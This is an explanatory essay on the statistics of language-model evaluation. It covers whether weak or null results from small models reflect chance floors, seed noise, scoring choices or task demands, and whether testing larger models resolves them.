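# Do larger language models escape the noise limits of small-model evaluations?

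## What are the chance floor and the noise floor?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. To find out what a model can do, researchers run an evaluation, in which they give it a fixed set of questions, mark each answer by a rule, and report the average mark as the score. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, treats the score as an experimental result, a noisy estimate of how the model would do on the wider population of questions that the test samples.

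Researchers usually compare two conditions, such as two training recipes, a prompt and a reworded version of it, or an intervention and its control, and the effect is the difference between their scores.

Researchers tend to look for effects in small models first, mainly because of cost. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the experiments involved in developing a model now cost more than the final training run. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group can afford hundreds of runs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gives another reason. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and rerun the test on exactly the same model, whereas a company's remote service does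 not guarantee access to the same model six months later.

A random choice of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) is less likely to work well on a smaller model. Lourie and colleagues tried many random choices and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A comparison of two recipes at the smallest sizes can therefore depend on which recipe happened to get better settings.

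### A model that guesses and a recipe that wobbles

The chance floor is the score a model gets by guessing, or by always failing where guessing cannot work. On a test with four choices per question, it is about 25%. Once a model is at the floor, the test cannot show any further loss of ability. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) scored 435 models of 51 to 355 million parameters on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a four-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Every model scored within five questions of 24.2%. The probabilities the models assigned to the answers varied on all 2,000 questions, but the most probable letter never changed. The scores reflected a fixed preference for one letter, and Biggs and colleagues left MMLU out of their results.

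A model does not score at this floor just because it is small. The same models scored between 25% and 27% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of how a passage continues, and Biggs and colleagues attribute this mainly to their short training, on 1 to 6 billion tokens (word pieces). They point to SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model that scores about 42% after training on almost 250 billion tokens. *Meta-rater* (2025) reports MMLU scores near 25% for all its 1.3-billion-parameter models and cites earlier work that found much the same below 7 billion. Those results describe models trained in particular ways and do not show that every model of those sizes will score near 25%.

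The noise floor is the size of difference that appears when nothing of interest has changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, encountered it after weeks of work fine-tuning models (training finished models further) to reason in Greek. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token, with 21 to 36 billion parameters in total and 3.6 to 4.0 billion active. Accuracy did not improve, so they built five more training corpora. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

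Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation of 4.4 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs, and they think the pattern looks more like an occasional collapse than even jitter. Either way, one run of each recipe would not have been enough to tell the recipes apart. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives a rule for comparing training setups: the gain should exceed the variation between runs of the same setup that differ only in their seed.

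The chance floor and the noise floor are separate problems. The 435 small models scored at the chance floor with hardly any variation between them, while the Greek runs scored far above chance but still varied by almost eight points.

### Where the variation comes from

Several things can change a model's score without a change in its underlying ability. A different sample of questions might have been easier. A model that samples its answers at random may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Changing the training seed produces a different model, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes the seed that sets the initial weights from the order of the training documents. The wording of the prompt and the rule for extracting an answer also affect the score.

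Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part for the choice of questions and a part for the sampled answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the same two parts and names the training seed among the further sources. With a term of its own for the training seed, the sum is

Var(score) = Q/n + A/(n × K × R) + T/R

Here n is the number of questions, K the number of answers sampled per question, and R the number of training runs, all tested on the same questions. Q is the variance in difficulty between questions, A the average variance between answers to one question, and T the variance between training runs. The formula assumes that a lucky training run scores higher across the whole test. If runs instead differ on scattered individual questions, part of that variation also averages out as n grows.

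| Source of variation | More questions | More answers per question | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions (Q) | shrinks | stays | stays |
| Sampled answers (A) | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| Training seed (T) | stays | stays | shrinks |

Training-seed noise can be much larger than the noise from Q and A. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives Q = 1/12 and A = 1/6. With 1,000 questions and one answer to each, the standard deviation from these two terms is 1.6 points. Adding a training-seed standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, raises the total to 4.7. Using ten times as many questions would lower the total only to 4.4, while averaging four training runs, each tested on the original 1,000 questions, would lower it to 2.5.

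Sampling more answers per question reduces the variance only up to a limit. In Miller's example, a second answer removes a third of the variance from questions and answers together, four answers remove half, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds. For a multiple-choice test, the analyst can instead use the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which makes A zero. Miller warns against setting the sampling temperature to zero so that the model always gives its likeliest answer. This rounds the score on each question to right or wrong, which triples the variance between questions in his example.

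The word "seed" can refer to training or to the sampling of answers. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, reports three runs of one finished model under different sampling seeds, with standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. These small deviations show that the score is reproducible. They are no basis for judging whether two models differ, as the paper notes, because all three runs used the same questions. They also don't show what a second training run would have scored.

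The formula doesn't account for prompt and scoring choices. Using one prompt throughout adds a fixed offset that more questions won't average out. Measuring that offset requires varying the prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this with 30 wordings of each question, and separately samples a single wording ten times. The effects of scoring can also be hard to separate from those of training. In the Greek run that fell to 68.7, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

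### From standard error to minimum detectable effect

The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would have over repeated draws of the test. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with overall probability p. A single right-or-wrong mark then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent marks has that variance divided by n, so

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 25% on 1,000 four-choice questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a score of 27% on such a test is still compatible with guessing.

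The formula requires independent questions. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets them wrong together. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when he accounted for this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own design includes a direct check by comparing two samples of the same model in a null test, where the true effect is zero by construction.

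For an effect one needs the standard error of a difference. If conditions A and B face different questions, their variances add. If they face the same questions, the analyst can subtract the marks question by question and work with the differences d:

Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and SE = √(Var(d)/n)

The covariance measures how much the two conditions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. When both have the same variance and their scores have a correlation of one half, the paired difference has the same variance as a single score, which is half the variance that separate question sets would give. Wang finds roughly this value across many pairs of models and tests, and suggests p(1 − p) as a rule of thumb for Var(d) when each model answers once. Two models that guess independently have zero covariance, so pairing does not reduce the variance of their difference.

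The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. By convention a researcher reports an effect when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The estimate then falls short of the line about half the time. To clear it in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, which gives

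MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that a paired comparison of two models scoring near 50% on it has a standard error of about 4 points, so the observed gap must reach 8 points to be significant. The minimum detectable effect is about 11 points. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. By the same rule of thumb, detecting a 5-point effect at this accuracy takes about 800 questions, and detecting a 1-point effect takes almost 20,000.

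*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines how well small subsets of a large test rank models. With 10 random MMLU questions, only models at least 20 points apart on the full test rank consistently in the right order. With 500 questions, a gap of 2 points is enough.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) computed minimum detectable effects for all 35 benchmarks of MedHELM, a collection of medical tests on which they compared nine leading models of the time. They applied the paired formula to each pair of models, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, and averaged the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages range from 0.007 for MedDialog, where models summarise conversations between patients and doctors, to 0.092 for RaceBias, where they classify texts as racially biased or not. MedDialog's value is low partly because a jury of three models grades the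 summaries, and averaged grades vary less than right-or-wrong marks. If the real differences between models shrink too, the smaller detectable effect does not make the test more sensitive.

Bedi and colleagues seem too generous in reading their table as support for the differences they found between models, at least where the scores are close. The two best average scores were 0.77 and 0.75, and on 23 of the 35 benchmarks the detectable effect is larger than that gap of 0.02. The calculation also leaves out variation between training seeds, since each of the nine models comes from a single training run.

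When the effect comes from a training recipe, the same reasoning applies to the number of training runs instead of the number of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

### Four readings of a weak result

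A researcher who finds a faint difference in a small model, or none, can claim that the model was too small and that a larger one will give a clear result. That claim is at issue here, and *NRGPT* (2025) provides an example. The paper compares a new network design with the standard one at equal size and finds the new design ahead on MMLU. It advises readers to take the result "with a grain of salt" because the models are small and the accuracies low, but it also expresses the belief that the numbers "hint at NRGPT's advantage at greater scales".

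Performance on a task is not guaranteed to improve steadily with model size. Lourie and colleagues describe tasks where it jumps, tasks where it falls, and tasks where it falls and then recovers, and they cite a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. A weak result from a small model can be interpreted in four ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

| Reading | More questions and runs on the small model | The same test on a larger model |
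|---|---|---|
| The effect is absent | The estimate closes in on zero | Nothing above the noise floor |
| The effect is real but too small for the test | A small difference emerges and keeps its sign | A similar small difference, missed again unless the noise falls or the effect grows |
| The small model cannot express the effect | The estimate closes in on zero | The effect appears once the model can do the task |
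| The effect exists only in small models | A difference emerges and keeps its sign | The difference shrinks and may vanish |

A study that claims an effect is absent has to state how small an effect it could have detected. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional stories sway models that are supposed to decide by rules. It finds no effect over 14,618 cases and reports that its design could detect a shift of 2.2 points, so any real shift is probably smaller than that. A null result on 100 questions would not support that conclusion.

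A model's answers can stay stable because it is unable to process changes to the prompt. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gave models psychological questionnaires while varying the instructions, the wording and the symbols for the options. Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, barely reacted to some of the changes. The paper concludes that the model failed to process those parts of the prompt, rather than being robust to them. The signal the questionnaires are meant to measure was close to zero in models below a billion parameters and grew stronger towards 14 billion.

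*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found the opposite trend in small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. This tendency weakened with size in every model family tested. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, the most the available hardware could handle, and the paper does not predict whether the effect is gone at 8 billion. The steady decline suggests a small-model artifact, but the range of sizes is too short to establish one. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which found that models judge weak research proposals too kindly, tested a wider range, from 2 to 122 billion parameters within one family. The smallest model recognised 31.0% of the weak proposals and the 35-billion model only 19.2%, so under ordinary prompting this bias did not fade as the models grew.

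More data on the small model can show whether an effect exists in that model. Finding out whether a missing effect would appear in a more capable model, or whether a present one would survive there, requires testing a larger model. But a null result in the larger model, taken alone, fits three of the four readings: the effect may never have existed, it may have disappeared with size, or the second test may have been as weak as the first.

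## How can a small model hide a real effect?

Blaming the small model for a weak result makes sense only if a real effect can exist in the model and barely change its score. This can happen in several ways, the simplest of which is guessing. A little algebra shows how much of an effect guessing can hide.

### Compression near the chance floor

Suppose a model can solve a share k of the questions on a multiple-choice test and guesses on the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its expected accuracy is

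P = c + (1 − c)k

Now suppose an intervention helps a weak model just as much as a strong one. "Just as much" needs a scale on which gains at different levels are comparable. A common choice is the log-odds of k, which is the logarithm of k/(1 − k). Adding 0.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of solving a question by about 1.22 wherever the model starts. A weak model starts with odds close to zero, so multiplying them adds very little to its score. For small changes the gain in accuracy is roughly

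ΔP ≈ (1 − c) × k(1 − k) × 0.2

The factor k(1 − k) is largest at k = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

The number of questions follows from the rule that the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. If the two conditions face separate sets of n questions, and one takes the variance at the starting accuracy, then

n = 2 × 2.8² × P(1 − P)/ΔP²

On a four-choice test (c = 0.25), adding 0.2 to the log-odds of k works out like this:

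| Share solved at the start (k) | Starting accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Questions per condition | Questions if guesses never succeed (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 28% | 0.6 points | 79,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 2.5 points | 5,800 | 2,200 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 3.5 points | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| 0.96 | 97% | 0.5 points | 16,500 | 12,200 |

To detect an effect of the same size in log-odds, the model that starts at 28% needs about 79,000 questions, roughly thirty times as many as the model that starts at 70%. Few tests are that long. Most of the 79,000 are needed because of guessing, since at k = 0.04 lucky guesses supply six of every seven correct answers. With open answers, where a guess almost never succeeds, the same model would need about 8,500 questions.

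This explanation assumes that the effect is constant in log-odds, which isn't guaranteed. If the intervention makes four more questions in every hundred solvable for both models, both gain 3 points, and the test detects the gain about equally well in either. Compression could explain why a test missed a real effect, but it isn't evidence that there was one.

The calculation also treats the guesses as independent draws, but the MMLU results of Biggs and colleagues showed that small models often don't guess that way. If a model has the same favourite letter under both conditions, its guesses cancel exactly when the conditions are compared question by question. The gain in the first row of the table would then change about 13 answers in 2,000, all from wrong to right, which chance would be unlikely to produce. So a small model at the floor may detect effects far better than its accuracy suggests,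 provided the researcher compares individual answers.

### All-or-nothing marking and the dispute over emergence

Open answers remove most of the guessing but can shrink an effect in another way if only completely correct answers get credit. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Suppose an answer has five tokens and an intervention raises p by 0.05. A model that starts at p = 0.50 goes from 3.1% of answers right to 5.0%, while one that starts at p = 0.90 goes from 59% to 77%, a gain almost ten times as large.

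Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much this formula matters. The dispute goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 scored near zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models of roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

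The survey also covered techniques, which are more relevant here because their benefits are effects. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved models with about 100 billion. A researcher who tested only the 8-billion model would have concluded that instruction tuning is harmful.

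In one case, researchers suspected other causes for a null result that turned out to be due to model size. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, a later model with the same basic design, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters.

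This is a good precedent for blaming a failure on model size, but Wei and colleagues could identify it only afterwards. They also list dozens of tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still performed at chance, and someone could have explained each of those failures by saying the model was too small. The size at which an ability appears is also not fixed. Wei and colleagues warn that better data can lower it, and they cite work that produced instruction following in smaller models with a different architecture soon after the result at 100 billion parameters.

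Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability with model size come mostly from how answers are scored. In their model, the loss per token (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) falls smoothly as a power of model size, so the probability of the correct token, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly. If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are correct, the chance of a correct answer is p^L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

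*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from how models are evaluated, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with size. With the strict marking but more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Over 92% of the jumps claimed on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice.

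Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even at model sizes where the score did not change. But they thought strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, whose answers involve no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold, because a mark changes only when the correct option overtakes the others. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

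The Brier score did not remove the jump everywhere. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth alternative measure doesn't explain why the exact-match score, the one people care about, rises so suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if only the coarse measure jumps. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), give an explanation that doesn't involve scoring. They attribute the apparent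 abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence of real jumps in ability. They examined checkpoints saved during training from Pythia, a family of open-weight models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stays very small and then rises sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so pass/fail scoring cannot explain the jump. The jump coincides with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each part of the network draws on. Copying the later patterns into the checkpoint before the jump recovers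 most of the ability. Larger models jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never do.

These models are tiny and the tasks very simple, and the abrupt changes happen during a single training run, not as model size increases. Many sudden changes at different times can also average out to a smooth curve, so Baherwani and colleagues contradict Schaeffer and colleagues less directly than it may seem. A 2026 overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the suddenness as disputed, and Lourie and colleagues conclude that choosing the metric carefully makes scaling less irregular but not regular. That conclusion seems about right, since strict marking produced many of the published jumps but probably not all of them.

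The dispute matters to anyone with a null result from a small model. Better measurement can reveal an effect if the ability grows smoothly but the score is too coarse to show it, but not if the model has yet to acquire the ability.

### Measuring success rates near zero

Sampling many answers to the same question can detect success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. In Hu and colleagues' version, PassUntil, the model samples answers until r of them have passed. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop at about 100,000 samples. A model with success rate P needs 1/P samples on average to get its first success, so this limit allows them to measure rates of around 0.00001.

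They trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that these tiny success rates already rose steadily with size. They used the smaller models to predict the 2.4-billion-parameter model's code-generation score, with a deviation of 0.05%. On some tasks, improvement sped up as the models grew, which the formula for multi-step answers does not explain, but the curve was still smooth.

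At such small values of r, the estimate r/K is biased upward, because an unusually early success raises it by far more than an unusually late one lowers it. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the average estimate over many repetitions is more than ten times too high, and with r = 2 it is still about twice the true rate. The standard correction is (r − 1)/(K − 1), which needs at least two successes. PassUntil also requires a task on which guessing scores zero, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. On a four-choice test, a model that guesses at random passes after about four attempts, so repeated sampling does not help with the compression in the table above.

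In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) needed 4,096 answers per problem to establish the true order of seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. When scores are near zero, the order can also depend on the measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions where their seven models scored 1.7% to 3.0%, they ranked the models by average accuracy and by how many problems each solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.62 at five attempts to 0.05 at fifty. An intervention that makes a model more reliable on a few problems but less varied in its attempts could therefore look helpful on one measure and harmful on the other.

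They propose making the test easier by degrees, by putting part of a worked solution into the prompt and varying how much of it the model sees. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models from an open series called Delphi score close to zero until their training takes about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scores above 7%. Ranking the seven AIME models by one hinted answer per problem also worked about as well as using five answers without hints. Ranking them by the probability they gave to the reference solution, a continuous measure, worked poorly on AIME and no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam.

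Hints can also help forecast a larger model's score. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the solution steers the weaker one's choice of words. Using this method on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9%, and a standard extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. The small models therefore contained usable information about the large one, although their raw scores showed almost none of it. Adding extra training runs to the original one at each size reduced the average forecasting error from 10.2 points to 3.3.

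However, Van Adrichem and colleagues compared models, not interventions on a single model. A prompt or training recipe might change how well a model uses hints without changing how well it solves problems, and a researcher who relies on hinted scores would have to rule that out. Hints also help some models very little. The Delphi models below 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole solution, reworded to leave out the final answer.

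### Task demands and answer format

A model may have the knowledge a test is meant to measure and still fail because the test also requires something else, such as following an instruction or answering with the right symbol. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, young children can look at the right object when they hear its name long before they can say the name. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands lower the scores of small models more than those of large ones.

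They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all of them base models without any fine-tuning. Each ability had a more demanding and a less demanding test:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
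| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the intuitive one | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognising the grammatical sentence of a pair | Answer "1" or "2" | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

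Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions as a difference in log probability for the word test and as a difference in log-odds for the other three. In most model families, the gap shrank as the models grew. It also shrank during the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model that they evaluated at ten stages on the digit and word tests. The Pythia models were the main exception, with roughly the same gap at every size in three of the four tests. Hu and Frank suspect this is because the Pythia models had much shorter training.

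The digit result is less convincing than its p-value makes it look. A model that knows nothing would sometimes pick the right answer from a list but almost never write it out, so it would show an enormous gap in log-odds without any hidden ability. In the intuition test, the gap for the smallest Pythia model was infinite. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because chance is 50% in both versions, but its p-value is borderline for one of four comparisons. The word test has neither weakness. On balance the pattern looks real, but its size is uncertain, and Hu and Frank used only one wording for each of the more demanding prompts.

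The grammar test is also the clearest comparison of answer formats. Asking for "1" or "2" is multiple choice, so the model has to connect a symbol with a sentence. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves, often called completion scoring, avoids that step. Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored barely above chance when they had to answer with a number, but they generally scored higher when their sentence probabilities were compared. If a change in training had improved their grammar, the numbered version could easily have missed it. The letter preference that Biggs and colleagues found on MMLU may be a similar failure.

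Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models often did better at producing an answer than at choosing one from a list, where some of the wrong options were deliberately tempting. Which format is easier depends on the options as well as the model, so a researcher who suspects a format problem has to try more than one format. That usually costs much less than moving to a larger model.

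### Floors in large models

These mechanisms make it reasonable to doubt a null result from a small model, but none of them is inherent to small models. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) provides an example of the reverse. It tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tool-use tasks. The tasks are divided into six levels of five, from following a simple instruction to planning over many steps under lasting constraints.

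On a planning task that involved assembling a set of purchases, the 8-billion-parameter model ministral-3:8b failed all five runs. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it must call the submission tool, it passed all five. With the same sentence added, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open-weight models of 26 and 32 billion parameters still failed every run. The run records show that ministral-3:8b had already been making the right series of tool calls, but then wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The other models went wrong earlier, so a reminder to submit could not help them.

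Someone who tested that sentence only on the larger models would have found no effect and wrongly assumed the same for the small one. The floor here depends on both the model and the task, and parameter count alone doesn't predict it.

Five runs are very few. Karmakar and Chatterjee give the improvement a 95% interval from +100 to +100 points, but their method resamples the observed runs, so it can't show any spread when those runs all agree. Even if the five runs were independent, zero out of five would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 52%, and five out of five with one as low as 48%. They are probably not independent, since they involve one task in two wordings at temperature zero, where repeated runs tend to give the same result. GPT-5 is also not completely stuck on this task, since it passed one of nine runs under the standard prompt and four of nine when it had twice as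 many steps. The explanation in the records is better evidence than the counts.

Two other experiments in the same study used larger samples. A prompt that told models to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models tested, by 5 and 6 points at 26 and 32 billion parameters and by 14 and 33 points at 4 and 8 billion. That fits Hu and Frank's idea that extra demands hurt small models more, but it also means the effect was clearer in the small models than in the large ones. In the Qwen3 family, turning off reasoning before the answer lowered scores on two-step tasks by 9 points at 8 billion parameters and 12 points at 14 billion, but raised them by 12 points at 32 billion. A null result at a size between 14 and 32 billion would therefore not be evidence that the effect is absent at smaller or larger sizes.

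Researchers can also miss an effect in a small model because they tuned it poorly, then wrongly blame its size. Earlier surveys had concluded that scaling laws, the regular relations between size and loss, are unreliable in models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found them in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, but only after a long search for good training settings. No law was visible when they tried 4 random settings per size. It was too noisy to estimate with 16, appeared with 64, and was accurate with 256.

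### Ceilings compress effects too

A larger model may score well above the floor but too close to the ceiling. In the last row of the first table, a model that starts at 97% gains only half a percentage point from the same effect. Detecting that gain takes about 16,500 questions per condition, six times as many as at 70%. In *AgentFloor*, the 26-billion-parameter model gemma4:26b passed every run at the simplest level, so no prompt could have improved its score there.

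GPT-5 scored 80% at that level. All nine of its failures were on one task, an incident summary, where it used technical terms that the automatic marking did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that their test setup is not at fault because smaller models pass the same task. That isn't convincing, since keyword marking penalises models that paraphrase. GPT-5 scored zero on this task for a reason unrelated to its ability, and an intervention that improved the content of its summaries would not have raised the score.

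Retesting on a larger model therefore helps with compression only if the new score is near the middle of the range. If the score rose from 28% to 97% on the same four-choice test, a researcher with 1,000 questions would still have far too few to detect the effect. An easier test for the small model, or a harder one for the large model, might help more.

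## Do larger models vary less from one training seed to the next?

Retesting on a larger model can lift a score above chance, but published repeated runs give little evidence that it also makes test scores vary less between training seeds. Between 14 million and 7 billion parameters, the spread between seeds shows no steady decline, and it depends at least as much on the test, the training settings and whether a run fails outright.

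The effect of the seed has to be considered separately for pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns from scratch, so the seed can set every initial weight and the order of hundreds of billions of tokens. Fine-tuning runs can all start from the same pretrained model, in which case the seed sets only the order of a much smaller dataset and the initial values of any weights the researcher adds.

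### Pretraining the same model again

The most systematic comparison of sizes is *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They took Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and trained each nine more times, for ten runs per size including the originals. The seed changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. On four tests where every size beat guessing, only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were of the largest size, 410 million parameters, and had sudden spikes in their training loss.

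Two failures in ten runs at 410 million parameters are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so they are weak evidence that failures become more common with size. Still, the ten runs at 160 million parameters were all stable, and nothing in them indicated that some of the larger runs would fail.

The paper also lists a variance for each size, 0.58 at 160 million parameters and 0.98 at 410 million. These figures can't show whether noise grows with size, because Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on each test to a standard deviation of 1 within each size before averaging the four tests. That removes any difference in spread between sizes, so the variance of the average depends only on r, the average correlation between the tests, and equals (1 + 3r)/4. A variance of 0.98 means that r is about 0.97, so at 410 million parameters a seed that did badly on one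 test did badly on all of them. At 160 million parameters r is only about 0.44. Averaging over many tests is a common way to reduce noise, but it would have done almost nothing to reduce the effect of the two failed runs.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained one standard 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds, using 100 billion tokens per run, and found large differences in scores. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), by 3 points on BoolQ (yes/no questions), and by 1 to 3 points on the other tests of this kind. They varied more on tests that require written answers, by 8 or 9 points on two that involve extracting facts from documents. Scores still varied substantially when he fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights.

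These figures appear to be gaps between the best and worst runs, which grow with the number of runs. With eight runs from a bell-shaped distribution, the gap averages about 2.8 standard deviations, so a 4-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Allen-Zhu advises readers to trust only differences larger than these gaps. This is close to the usual 5% significance test for comparing two single runs, which requires a difference of 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations.

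*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* has the largest models, with ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters. All ten used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints, for seven of the paper's 14 scores. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect when each of two recipes is run once, which is 2.8 × √2 times the seed standard deviation. It includes only seed noise.

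| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Minimum detectable effect, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed hard tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
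| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 4.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.5 |

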